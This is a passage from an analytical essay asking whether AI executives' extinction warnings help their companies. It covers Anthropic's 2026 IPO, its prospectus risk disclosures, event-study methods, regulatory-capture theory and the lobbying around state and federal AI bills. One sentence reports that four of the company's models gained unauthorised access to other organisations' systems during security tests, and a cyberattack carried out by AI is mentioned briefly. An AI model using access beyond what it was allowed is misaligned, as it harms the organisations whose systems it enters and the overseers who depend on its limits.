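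These remarks come from a few people in a single week. If Sarma is right that investors hardly discuss extinction, the warnings can't be much of a conscious reason for them to invest. Singh's remark about publicity could still be true, because a company can gain from being in the news even if investors ignore what the news is about.

### Anthropic's flotation

Two months later, investors could act on their opinions by buying shares in Anthropic's IPO. The company priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the resulting valuation at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. The company raised $81 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17%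 after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) notes that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day and US indexes hit seven-month lows.

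So the warnings did not frighten away enough investors to matter. It is much harder to tell whether they attracted any, because buyers had plenty of other reasons to invest. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considered disappointing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. New shares also commonly rise on their first day because the banks that sell them tend to set the price a little low. Amodei's and Hubinger's warnings had been public for two months when the price slid from $111.50 to about $97, so they can't by themselves explain why it fell within half an hour.

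SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes an industry waiting to learn whether the market would reward Anthropic's attention to safety with a higher valuation. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that this might make some investors value the stock less. The share price reflects all such considerations together, so nobody can tell from it how much any one of them contributed.

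The statements Anthropic chose to make to investors are a little more informative. In the roadshow video, as quoted by Inquisitr, Amodei promised "an age of miracles" if the company got things right, and also said that it had to manage the risks carefully. That is mostly a conventional pitch. The founders' letter to shareholders comes closer to the premise of the sales argument, that danger implies power. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the letter's remark that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay, who reports on technology for the Associated Press, thinks AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

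### Business customers and the public

Direct evidence about business customers is scarce. Ortutay reports that Anthropic courts them by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. General alarm about AI could then help its sales, since a firm that believes AI is dangerous may prefer the supplier that seems most careful. But choosing Claude over a competitor's model for that reason is different from buying AI because it might destroy civilisation. To be useful, a survey of buyers would have to separate these two motives.

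Companies give ordinary reasons for buying less AI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that Uber's chief operating officer found AI costs "harder to justify". It also reports that Microsoft was giving up some of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a decision that Fortune linked to their cost. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to unpopular models, its terms for keeping customers' data and a strong competing model from OpenAI. None of these explanations involves catastrophe. The September warnings also came in the last three weeks of the quarter, so any effect on large contracts would barely have shown in its revenue.

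Business customers might still act on a fear that they don't mention, such as Calo's fear of being left behind. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, cites a study of 6,000 chief executives and other executives that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February. About two-thirds reported using AI, but the vast majority had seen little effect on their operations. That would fit anxious firms rushing to buy AI, but it would fit equally well with firms trying a promising tool that takes time to produce results.

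The public's reaction is easier to see, and it looks bad for companies selling AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in early 2026 found that 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* linked this to executives' bleak statements. The message that AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, and that perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, helps raise funds but frightens consumers. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, thought some of the warnings might simply be honest.

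The poll measures approval, not purchases, and people use many things they dislike. It also can't show that the executives caused the dislike. In the same months, Americans were hearing about rising electricity bills and the dangers of AI to children, and either could have turned people against AI.

Public hostility can still matter to investors. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would list the backlash as a key risk in its prospectus. In October, Ortutay reports, the company did warn that opposition to data centres could restrict its business. Anthropic can probably withstand some unpopularity with consumers, because much of its revenue comes from a small number of large customers. But it needs electricity and planning permission, and people who aren't customers have some say over both.

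### The softer tone of spring 2026

Some executives seem to have reached the same conclusion. In April, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and police found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would drive humanity extinct. A week later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to tone down its language. Angelo quotes him as saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible".

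In May, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about jobs, because AI had eliminated fewer junior office jobs than he had expected. Amodei, who had warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, now said that falling AI costs might create new demand for workers. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* pointed out that the change came just before OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

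One reading is that fear had turned out to be bad for business. Hostile voters might demand restrictions and nervous savers might not buy shares, so executives started to reassure them. If so, the sales argument is wrong, at least about the general public. A more cynical reading is that executives say whatever the business needs. On this reading, they predicted upheaval when that helped to raise money from venture capitalists, who like large bets, and predicted jobs once they wanted money and patience from everyone else. That would be a reason to distrust them, but it would also mean that they had stopped believing, if they ever did, that alarm was good publicity with every audience.

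Altman said the facts had changed his mind, and some did support him. Employers had added 178,000 jobs in March, and Axios cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that openings for software engineers had risen more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen. But not everyone in the industry had softened their warnings. In the same week as Altman's remark, even though Anthropic was about to submit its draft prospectus, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale.

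All of this was about jobs. A prediction that AI will replace half of a firm's junior staff is also an estimate of what the firm could save on wages, so it advertises the product to employers much more directly than a prediction of extinction does. The extinction warnings came back in September, after Anthropic had submitted its draft and before it had sold a share. If its executives had decided that fear in general would spoil the flotation, it was an odd time for Amodei to write about botnets taking over the internet. However, he was responding to Coxon, and saying nothing might have looked worse. The company first tried to reassure people. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who defended Anthropic's safety record and said the company had always been open about the risks.

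### Warnings in a prospectus

Anthropic repeated the warnings to potential investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became available on 26 October. A company must file this form with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. The filing is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that it has 69,800 words on risk, compared with 50,400 in the filing of the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic reports concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

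Companies have a legal reason to warn investors about risks. Under US law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the statement lists the risks, and a model later causes a disaster and the shares collapse, shareholders will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned. Specific warnings also make a court less likely to find that a company's optimistic forecast misled anyone.

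Companies keep adding to their lists of risks because an unnecessary warning does them almost no harm, while omitting a necessary one may do a great deal. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies stock market flotations, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They must also avoid describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility, because that can mislead investors. This helps explain why Anthropic disclosed, as Mills reports, that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

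Extinction would have been especially awkward to leave out. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger had just published an estimate of more than 10% for its probability, and that Amodei has put it at between 10% and 25%. A shareholder's lawyer could have cited those numbers against a prospectus that mentioned only risks such as competition and staff turnover.

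The State of AI had predicted in September that Anthropic's prospectus would present catastrophe as a risk of regulatory trouble, reputational damage and legal liability, and it largely did. In the passages that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that AI might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that this "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote very little about the risks to everybody else. Mowshowitz read the document closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

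If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, it counts against the idea that Anthropic's executives see fear as their best pitch to investors, because they could have made more of it there. The evidence is modest, since lawyers check every sentence of such a document with lawsuits in mind. The same caution applies to critics who treat the prospectus as fear marketing, because the law would have pushed even a company that wanted to avoid the subject to mention it.

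Anthropic also told investors that its warnings might cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed its policy positions and its executives' statements among the risks. Both had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, and might lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts or trouble with employees' visas. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), The Straits Times reports that the company admitted in a September draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. A list of risks doesn't show how large these costs are, but they would reduce any profit from the warnings.

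Securities law also makes it risky to stir up fear deliberately before a stock market flotation, because the law limits how far a company may promote its shares before it has filed publicly. Anthropic's June announcement was accordingly very dull, and stated that it was not an offer to sell anything. The State of AI accepts that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic, but doubts that the details support the theory of a planned stunt.

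### The study that is missing

Economists have a standard method for finding out what an announcement does to a share price, called an event study. They estimate how the share would probably have moved anyway, and subtract that from how it did move. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The researcher estimates α and β from the share's returns over an earlier period, often several months. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move.

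Suppose a listed AI company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and its chief executive warns of catastrophe on a day when the market falls 1%. The share would normally fall 1.5%, but it rises 0.5%, so the abnormal return is +2%. If the share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, a return of that size is not unusual, and this one warning provides almost no evidence for or against the sales argument.

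Suppose the researcher then collects 25 such warnings, and the abnormal returns still average 2%. The standard error is now 2.5 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.5 percentage points. The average is four times that, so chance is no longer a good explanation. But perhaps the company released a new model on 15 of those days, and the returns averaged 3.2% on those days and 0.2% on the other ten. The standard error for the ten days is about 0.8 points, so the warnings would have had no detectable effect on their own, and the new models may account for the whole 2% average.

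The effect of a warning is harder to isolate in real cases, because the warning and the product news are often in the same announcement. In April Anthropic said in a single statement that Mythos Preview was dangerous and extremely capable. Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace because AI had been advancing so fast, and an investor could have responded to either the call to slow down or the evidence of rapid progress. The essay also came out on a Saturday, when the markets were closed, so by Monday any reaction to it would have been mixed up with reactions to the rest of the weekend's news.

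Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* describes a week in which a 7,000-word memo about a hypothetical future of mass automation spread online and sent markets tumbling. Shares in DoorDash, Uber, American Express and Mastercard, which the memo mentioned, each fell by 4% or more. IBM fell 13% the same week, but Axios attributes that to Anthropic's announcement of a tool for old computer code, so a measure of the memo's effect should leave it out. A frightening essay can apparently move share prices, but these were shares in companies that AI might replace, so their fall is weak evidence of how such essays affect the companies that make AI.

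More basically, Anthropic had no listed shares until 19 November, so researchers have no daily price to study for most of the period in dispute. Private funding rounds are too rare to help. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, but a great deal happened in between. Researchers could study listed companies with large Anthropic deals, such as Amazon and Google, but these are so big that a change in Anthropic's fortunes might barely affect their share prices. Mowshowitz uses prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and estimates that the third-quarter figures lowered Anthropic's implied value by about 4%. This shows that the market responds to news, though bets on a private company's value are a rough substitute for a share price.

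The flotation can't serve as the event either. The shares rose 17% on a day when the Nasdaq fell 2.3%, but there was no trading history from which to estimate the β needed to calculate an abnormal return, and the rise was measured from a price that Anthropic and its banks had chosen the evening before. Once the shares have traded for several months, somebody could do the study properly, if Anthropic issues some warnings on days when it isn't also releasing a model.

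### What researchers have measured instead

Two papers come fairly close to the subject. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) looks for days on which the shares of many AI-related US companies moved unusually far at once, then excludes the days that also shook every other industry. The remaining shocks, which are particular to AI, coincided with acquisitions, new products, new versions of existing ones, and regulations or policies.

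The method measures the size of a share's movement but not its direction. For each share, Campos-Martins takes the day's unexpected return, divides it by how much the share normally varies, squares the result and subtracts one. A share that rises or falls by three times its normal variation therefore scores eight. This is sensible for measuring risk, but it can't show whether warnings make AI companies richer, because that requires knowing whether the shares went up or down. Warnings are also not among the types of event that Campos-Martins identified.

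In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi study the yields on US government bonds, which are roughly the interest rates at which the government borrows. If people expect AI to make everyone extremely rich, or to kill everyone, they have less reason to save for the future, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Andrews and Farboodi call these extremes "bliss" and "doom". In their model, the two affect asset prices identically, because money is of no use after either.

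Andrews and Farboodi looked at the weeks around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 by five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Bond yields fell by up to about 0.12 percentage points on average, and were still lower 15 trading days after the release. In the simplest version of their model, this means that investors had come to expect slower economic growth, had cut their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.21 percentage points, or some mixture of the two. Their analysis depends on treating the release dates as if they were random, and they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

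If the result holds, new models did not make bond investors more afraid of extinction, unless lower hopes for growth outweighed that fear. But the result is about how government bonds responded to model releases, so it doesn't show how warnings affect AI companies' shares. Andrews and Farboodi point out that those shares could rise while yields fell, for instance if the companies made large profits by replacing workers at slightly lower cost but added little to growth.

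## The argument that the warnings win favourable regulation

A company can also profit from public fear without selling more, if the fear leads politicians to pass laws that hurt its competitors more than itself. Critics who suspect AI companies of this say that executives warn of catastrophe and voters then demand rules. Few legislators understand the technology, so they ask the companies that build it for help, and the companies suggest safety plans, audits or licences. These cost roughly the same for a firm of any size, so they may put a start-up out of business while barely affecting a giant. They are harder still on open models, which anyone can download and alter, because a developer can't supervise a model after giving it away. Once the start-ups and open models are gone, the companies that gave the warnings have the market to themselves.

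### Railways, bootleggers and Baptists

The classic account of such behaviour is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that a powerful industry would seek rules from the government rather than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

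Stigler also looked for private interests in the details of rules. In the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the trains, the limit was 7,000 pounds. A lorry does no extra damage to a road by stopping at a second station, so concern for the roads can't explain the difference.

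Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though economists now associate the idea with him. According to a critique in ProMarket, he also claimed too much by presenting capture as the rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules that make people safer on balance can still favour large firms. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer and led many of the smaller ones to close. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can bear the cost far better than small ones. Few people conclude that medicines should go untested, and an AI law could likewise be good even if it helped Anthropic.

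In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such laws win support. His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers profited.

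In Yandle's story, the Baptists can be sincere, and right about drink. They are also a separate group from the bootleggers, whereas critics of the AI companies suspect that the executives giving the warnings are the same people seeking to profit from regulation.

### What a fixed cost does to competition

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year, whatever its size. A large firm has 10 million customers who each pay $200 a year, so the law costs it 50 cents per customer. For a small firm with 50,000 customers at the same price, the law costs $100 per customer. If each customer brings in $80 more than it costs to serve them, the law turns the small firm's profit of $4 million a year into a loss of $1 million, and the firm closes.

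The large firm has also spent $5 million, and taking over all 50,000 customers earns it only $4 million. It comes out ahead if the law closes three such competitors:

150,000 customers × $80 − $5 million = $7 million

An incumbent therefore gains from a costly rule only if the profit on the customers it takes over is larger than its own cost of complying. If legislators exempt every company with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firms, which take in $10 million each, pay nothing and stay open. The large firm, which takes in $2 billion, pays the $5 million and gains nothing. If it had lobbied for the law to get rid of start-ups, it would have had reason to oppose the exemption.

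Exemptions of this kind are common in politics. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence over political decisions than in the market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest received 3.8%.

### Who makes the charge

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, made the accusation in 2023. He told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", Business Insider reported. He repeated the charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he accepted in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) that AI's effect on cybersecurity was a legitimate risk, but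 he still complained that lobbyists used "science-fiction narratives" about extinction to impose burdensome rules.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released open models, wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduces. He thought that academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition, which casts them as Yandle's Baptists.

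Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher rules. LeCun responded by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century.

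The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's characters to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected". He argues that the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He also counts some apparent Baptists as bootleggers, including safety researchers whose salaries, he says, depend on alarm. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), cites this reasoning in *The Precautionary Empire* to explain why it built its own political programme.

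The most influential version came from David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, who wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Altman's complaint about Mythos, that fear helps to keep AI in few hands, is closely related. Andreessen and Sacks invest in start-ups, and Ng and LeCun have long promoted open models, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false.

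### The opposite charge

Kayser-Bril, of the organisation AlgorithmWatch, makes almost the opposite accusation, that the companies talk about distant catastrophe to avoid binding rules now. In the spring of 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were dealing with discrimination, deepfakes and pollution of the information people rely on. Executives including Musk then signed a letter asking for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused development.

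That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction. A few seconds later she praised the "voluntary rules" that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that within months she was pushing to water down much of the Act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

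The order of events suggests that the warnings caused the retreat, but doesn't establish it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the European Union hurried to extend the Act to generative models in the same period. The alarm of 2023 therefore coincided with new rules as well as weaker ones.

Both charges involve frightening the public, but they imply different lobbying. If companies use fear to shut out competitors (the capture version), they should support binding rules and licences and resist exemptions for small firms. If they use fear to gain time (the delay version), they should praise voluntary commitments and oppose binding bills, or propose weak substitutes. A company whose warnings are sincere should accept rules that burden it, even when those rules exempt its small competitors.

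### What the companies did about state laws

The first serious test of this argument was California's SB 1047, in 2024. Companies that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan for it, hire outside auditors and be able to shut it down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on one model, so the bill would not have applied to most of them.

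OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the industry's enthusiasm for rules shaped by its own experts with its resistance to "even this narrow regulatory intervention". Anthropic asked for amendments, won many of them and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

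CSIS recalls that OpenAI had openly advocated licences for powerful models, which is what the capture version of the argument would lead one to expect. But OpenAI opposed California's proposal, which was milder than a licence. The opponents had a real argument, since a developer might have been held responsible for what strangers did with a modified copy of its model. That would have been a serious problem for open models, but it was less obviously a problem for OpenAI, which kept its best models closed.

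California's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the audits and most of the liability. It has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the California law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who worries that AI companies may capture their regulators, had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. Wiblin attributes his change of position to the new abilities of "reasoning" models.

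New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill amended to bring it closer to California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the amended bill.

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from liability for catastrophes, such as the deaths of 100 or more people. The protection would have applied only to developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the catastrophe deliberately or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

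The protection covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have given large firms a benefit that start-ups couldn't share. Of all the state measures, this one looks most like what Stigler's theory describes. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

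The exemptions count heavily against the simplest capture theory. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt the start-ups that Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to hurt. Ng had proposed something similar in a written statement to the Senate, recommending rules that grow with a company's reach, so that a start-up with 100 users would not face the same burdens as a very large company. He could still object to these laws because he wanted to regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves, but he could not object that they crush small firms.

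A company can still use regulation against its large competitors if the law requires things that it already does and they don't. SB 53 required little new from Anthropic, whose voluntary safety framework had been public since 2023. But the law can't have put OpenAI, Google and Meta at much of a disadvantage, because they had published frameworks too.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee made compliance a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. OpenAI had asked the White House that spring for federal relief from state laws, while Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.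 Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives safety groups some of the credit but notes that many opponents were mainly worried about children and other immediate matters.

The next attempt to override state laws offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, as ArcaMax reports. It would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

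Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. In July the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which added outside evaluators but still overrode state laws on frontier AI.

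In October somebody leaked a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counted as a safe model. To stop a dangerous release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to weigh the harm of a ban to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to weigh the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, along with the RAISE Act and SB 315.

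Only a month earlier, Amodei had called for outside evaluators, common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Hashim acknowledges that the draft included good provisions on security and on models that escape containment, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim suggests a motive other than delay: Anthropic wanted protection from arbitrary orders because the Trump administration had already targeted it. That would explain the role of the courts, but it does not explain well why auditors could certify themselves.

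The reaction also shows a problem with Andreessen's version of the bootleggers and Baptists, because some of the campaigners in the Baptists' role denounced Anthropic's draft instead of giving it cover. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including several that campaign on existential risk, had sent the Senate a letter asking it to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, and to leave room for stronger state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had signed the letter, said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry".

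*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three tougher proposals that were before Congress by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

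The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm other people. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the measures would not start for 18 months. A company's choice among these bills is better evidence of its motives than its position on the earlier ones. A company that wanted protection from newcomers would like MONITOR's licences but not SAFE's liability, and one that wanted to gain time would choose FRONTIER. Amodei's September essay commits him to something much closer to SAFE.

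### Campaign money

The same disagreements show in the money that AI companies and their executives put into the 2026 elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest is Leading the Future, which favours rapid development and lighter regulation. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Nearly all of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave personally. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the committee and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April.

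Public First Action, on the other side, is a non-profit that advocates AI safety and is tied to three super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million, and it doesn't have to name its other donors, as Citation Needed points out. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker compiled from public filings, puts spending on races up to 22 June at $26.3 million for Leading the Future, $18.9 million for the Public First groups and $1.9 million for Meta. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

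Both sides spent money on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran and lost. By May, AI committees had spent $4.16 million to support him and $2.86 million to oppose him, according to Guardrails Alliance (2026).

These sums are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's version of the capture argument. He predicts that incumbents will want regulation and start-ups will suffer from it, but the president of a leading incumbent and two of the best-known start-up investors paid for the same campaign against it. Brockman's gifts were personal, and a person can want national standards while disliking state laws. Still, he and Altman have since called publicly for standards to keep people "in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. Kayser-Bril would expect this combination of warnings about control and funding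 for lighter regulation.

Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies accuse AI safety groups of promoting rules that will favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many campaigners are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

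### Which version fits which company

OpenAI's conduct has fitted each version of the argument at different times. Its early support for licences fits the capture version. Its opposition to SB 1047 and SB 53, its request for preemption and its support for a liability shield fit the delay version better. It accepted the RAISE Act only after New York had made the bill similar to a law that already bound the company in California. OpenAI could also have done all this without a plan, if it likes regulation in principle but dislikes most of the particular bills.

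Neither version of the argument fits Meta or Andreessen Horowitz, because both versions are about companies that issue warnings. Andreessen dismisses the danger, and LeCun did the same while he worked at Meta. The two companies' opposition to regulation is ordinary lobbying by businesses that expect it to cost them money. Musk doesn't fit well either, because he supported SB 1047 when it would have bound xAI, although a company trying to catch up might have hoped the law would slow its leading competitors more.

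Anthropic's record is the most mixed. Its support for SB 53 and its opposition to the moratorium and the liability shield did nothing to remove small competitors, and they brought binding rules closer. It gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter regulation, and its stance had drawbacks for the company, including Sacks's attack. These are decent reasons to think that Anthropic wanted some regulation for reasons other than commercial advantage. The October draft is evidence against this, since it would have replaced state laws with federal rules that the government could hardly tighten or enforce.

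The proposal to slow AI down could still be regulatory capture. The AI Daily Brief reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development, and that critics immediately called it regulatory capture. A limit on capability growth that applied only to the most advanced models would let everyone else catch up, but one that held every company to the same rate of improvement would preserve the present ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Anyone who suspects Anthropic's motives can therefore examine which kind of limit it asks for, much as Stigler examined the weight limits in Texas.

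## The argument that the warnings distract from present harms

Kayser-Bril's complaint about European politicians is one example of a broader argument. People and governments can attend to only so much at once, and extinction is so dramatic that it gets too much of their attention. Meanwhile, AI systems already in use discriminate, help the police watch people and depend on badly paid labour, and the companies responsible escape blame.

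### The harms the critics have in mind

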